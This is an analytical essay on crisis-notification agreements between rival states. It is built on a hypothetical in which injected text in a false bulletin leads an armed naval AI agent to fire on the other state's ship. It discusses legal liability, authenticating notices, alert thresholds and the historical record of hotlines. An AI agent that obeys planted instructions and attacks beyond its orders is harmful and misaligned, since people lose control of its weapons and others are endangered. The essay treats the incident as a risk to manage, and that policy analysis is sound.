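For the first day, a notice that omits the cause is a good compromise, because State B mainly needs to know whether another shot is coming. The omission becomes harder to defend as the days pass, because once State A has changed its filters to block the manipulative text, it has much less reason to keep that text secret.

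### Would a notice count as an admission?

State A's lawyers may advise against sending a notice, because State B could use it in a claim for damages. The standard reference on such claims is a set of articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, though the UN General Assembly formally took note of them.

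Under Articles 4 and 7, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as its navy, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The articles do not mention software, and an AI agent is not a member of the navy's personnel. But people in State A's navy armed the vessel, set its rules and sent it out, so State A could hardly argue that the shot had nothing to do with the navy. State A may calm State B's government by saying it has found no order to fire, but that is a weak legal defence.

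State A might instead plead force majeure, which excuses a state if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to meet an obligation, such as when a storm pushes a military aircraft across a border. Under Article 23, the plea fails if the state's own conduct helped to cause the situation or if the state had assumed the risk. State A could say that nobody foresaw the false bulletin. State B would answer that engineers had warned about prompt injection for years and that State A had armed an AI agent anyway. State B seems to have the better argument. Even if State A won, Article 27 would leave open whether it owed compensation.

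A 1906 case suggests how such a claim might go. A bullet from a French warship at rifle practice fatally wounded an American officer on the USS Chattanooga as it entered a Chinese harbour. The US government accepted that this was an accident but argued that proper precautions would have prevented it, and obtained reparation.

State A could also argue that an unintended shot broke no international obligation. Whether it did is harder to settle, and a notice calling the shot unintended would support State A's argument.

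In a short notice, State A therefore admits little that State B could not prove from its own radar and the damage to its ship. A longer notice could do more harm, for instance by revealing that State A had known about the weakness and done nothing. To limit this risk, the agreement could include a no-prejudice clause, under which a notice is not an admission of responsibility and neither side may use it as evidence in a claim. The International Law Commission uses similar wording in Article 27, where pleading an excuse is "without prejudice" to the question of compensation. The clause should protect only the notice, so that State B could still prove the same facts from other evidence.

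With such a clause, State A's duty officer could answer a lawyer who wants to hold message 1 until the morning. The clause would not stop newspapers in State B from calling the notice a confession, and it might not bind a court in a third country. The legal objection is weak even without the clause, but admitting a fault would still be politically damaging.

### Forged notices and broken lines

An impostor could clear an area of sea for an attack by telling State B to keep its ships 15 nautical miles from a given point. A forged apology could make State B's crews relax too soon. *Securing the Signal* (Steins, 2025) describes fake video calls with European officials, and Walker and Wehsener mention prank callers who got through to world leaders.

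Steins proposes that the sender's device check a fingerprint, iris or voice before it transmits a message. Steins rates voice recognition as the easiest of these to misuse and iris scans as among the hardest. But State B would have to trust that State A's device had made the check.

A digital signature suits a text channel better. State A signs each message with a secret key, and State B checks the signature with a matching public key that it received by hand in peacetime. If anyone changes a single character, the check fails. The 1963 hotline relied on a similar handover of coding tapes through the embassies. However, a signature proves only that somebody used State A's key, and Walker and Wehsener warn that insiders and rogue factions may also sabotage a line. State A could reduce that risk by requiring two officers to sign.

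A correctly signed notice could still contain planted text, so a person in State B should read any part of it that is not a number or a fixed code before a language model translates it.

Signatures do not help if the channel itself fails. *Call Me Maybe*, a Founders Pledge review of hotlines, reports that a Finnish farmer accidentally ploughed through the hotline's cable in 1965. Walker and Wehsener describe a more worrying failure inside the American military in 1961. The link between the air defence command and the nuclear bomber force's headquarters broke down by accident, and officers at the headquarters wondered whether an attack had begun. If the channel between State A and State B failed just after the shot, each might suspect the other of cutting it.

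Steins would like many countries to build a shared backup network of satellite links, simple relays and ground stations that could work without the internet. Two rivals could have a backup much sooner by also sending every urgent notice through their embassies. If the messages were numbered, State B could tell when one was missing. If the two copies differed, it should ask for a repeat and meanwhile keep its ships clear of any vessel its own radar shows nearby. These steps make forgery manageable, but a second route only partly protects against sabotage, because a capable attacker could try to block both routes.

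### How many notices would be too many?

Suppose State A runs 500 military agents and each comes across one suspicious text a day. If State A reported every text, State B would receive more than 180,000 notices a year, and its duty officers might overlook the one about a gun. But a very high threshold for reporting would leave the channel almost unused, and Walker and Wehsener argue that regular use builds trust and makes a channel familiar before a crisis.

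The two states could separate urgent alerts from routine reports. State A would send an urgent alert if an agent fired a weapon, aimed at State B's forces, or damaged State B's computer systems, or if an armed vessel stopped obeying orders. A monthly summary could cover planted text that an agent had ignored. State B can observe most of the urgent events itself, so it would often notice if State A failed to report one.

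A hostile government might still send dozens of alerts to dull State B's attention before an attack. If the sender had to withdraw the system concerned after every alert, doing so would weaken its own forces. The same rule could discourage honest reports of near misses, so an agent that aimed without firing might be withdrawn for only a day or two. The first thresholds will probably be wrong, but the two sides can adjust them at a yearly meeting if they record which alerts were useful.

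### Could a channel make both sides bolder?

The economist Thomas Schelling, who suggested a direct line between Washington and Moscow in 1958, also explained why one might be dangerous. He argued that rivals hold back partly because a confrontation could escalate even if nobody wants it to. Stokes and Cooper (2020), in *Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms*, apply this to the United States and China. If leaders believe they can resolve an accident by talking, they may be more willing to risk one.

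Suppose State A sends 100 patrols a year, 1% of patrols lead to a dangerous incident, and 2% of incidents lead to war. The yearly risk of war is then about 2%. If a notification channel halved the chance that an incident led to war, the risk would fall to about 1%. But if State A felt safer and doubled its patrols, the risk would return to about 2%, with twice as many incidents. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured whether governments respond this way.

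Stokes and Cooper offer one piece of indirect evidence, a press report that Beijing had told its officers not to fire first in a crisis with the United States. If the report is true, they think Beijing probably gave the order because it doubted it could control what followed. They believe China gives its forces more freedom to act against weaker neighbours, where it is more confident of staying in control. A reliable line to Washington might ease Beijing's doubts about control and so make it less cautious. Chinese critics make nearly the same complaint about American patrols. Stokes and Cooper conclude that Washington should choose arrangements that restrain risky conduct, and should involve China's neighbours.

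A notification channel is less likely to encourage risk-taking if using it has serious consequences for the notifying state. A commander who would lose the use of six vessels for weeks after an incident has good reason to prevent one. The risk of carelessness may be greater earlier, when a defence ministry decides how thoroughly to test an agent. Officials could be tempted to approve a poorly tested agent if they already had an accepted way to explain its mistakes. A duty to pay compensation would reduce that temptation, but only if the sums were large enough to matter to the ministry.

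A notification channel could also create false confidence. Pacific Forum argued in 2022 that another US-China hotline would create "false hope" of settling disputes faster, because Beijing treats such lines as tools for manipulating a crisis. Stokes and Cooper cite an estimate that the two militaries used their telephone link only four times from its creation in 2008 through 2014. Captains in both navies should therefore have orders that keep them safe even if no notice arrives.

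A working line can also carry threats. In June 1967 Premier Kosygin used the hotline to warn of a clash that could lead to "a grave catastrophe", and President Johnson responded by moving the Sixth Fleet towards Syria. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger helped draft a hotline message meant to keep pressure on Moscow. Miller recounts both cases and still considers hotlines an insurance policy worth having. Steins describes a worse outcome in Syria, where Russia warned American forces to leave a position and they replied that they were staying. The Russians misread the reply and attacked, and dozens of Russians became casualties. A fixed format leaves less room for threats than an open line, but the recipient can still misunderstand a message.

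An agreement can also create new grievances. CNAS warned in 2024 that one side in a crisis could treat a violation of agreed rules as justification for escalating. If State A had promised a notice within 15 minutes but took two hours because its link had failed, State B might see bad faith, when without the promise it would have seen only a delay. It would be safer to count the 15 minutes from when State A learns of the shot, and to accept a first message with very little information.

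### Do hotlines and confidence-building measures reduce conflict?

Research has not settled whether a notification channel could be abused or do harm. *Call Me Maybe* found little empirical evidence on hotlines and no good way to tell what would have happened without them. Washington and Moscow have never published a full list of the times they used theirs, and the declassified cases may not be typical. Rivals also tend to set up hotlines when relations are improving, and better relations could by themselves make crises easier to resolve.

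The review classified the hotline messages of the 1967 war, all of which are now public. About 86% were attempts to manage the crisis, 5% were threats, and the rest were mixed or unclear. Messages meant to calm the crisis did not necessarily do so, and one threat prompted a fleet to move.

One case in the review closely resembles State A's. On 28 December 1984, the Soviet Union reportedly used the hotline to tell the United States about a missile it had launched by mistake. The missile appeared to be heading for Hamburg but crashed in Finland. This would be the best precedent for a successful notice, but there is little historical evidence about what happened. A year earlier, when a NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed Moscow, neither side is known to have used the line.

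Bernauer and colleagues collected 303 treaties and international organisations that served as confidence-building measures between 125 pairs of rivals from 1945 to 2006. They rated the "expected" effectiveness of each on a five-point scale, and gave the 1972 naval agreement a three. They based the ratings on what the texts require, not on whether the rivals fought less afterwards, so the ratings alone cannot show that any of the measures worked.

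Other comparisons are only loosely relevant. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* examines 22 agreements and finds that they tend to fail when great-power rivalry is combined with limits on military strength. A notification channel sets no such limits, which is mildly encouraging. *Is security still the chiefest enemy?* (2024) finds that military exercises remained a point of conflict in Cold War Europe despite measures to make them less alarming. *Confidence-Building Measures and Norm Diffusion in South Asia* (Nair and Basu, 2021) finds that a measure's results depended on its timing, its purpose and outside politics, so good drafting alone would not ensure that a channel works.

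The border between India and China shows why success is hard to define. Agreements to limit forces there did not prevent deadly clashes from 2020 onwards. But the soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of guns, and CNAS thinks the agreements may have kept deaths down.

The evidence about how governments read each other's signals is somewhat better. More than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63 indicate that Soviet actions influenced the White House more than Soviet statements did, and private statements more than public ones. This favours combining a private notice with a visible stand-down, although the documents cover only one crisis and one government.

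Researchers could test a channel by running the same simulated crisis with many groups of players and giving only half of them the channel. According to *Call Me Maybe*, no known wargame had tested hotlines this way. If a channel reduced the share of groups that retaliated from 50% to 30%, researchers would need about 190 groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even a study that large would show only how people behave in a simulated crisis.
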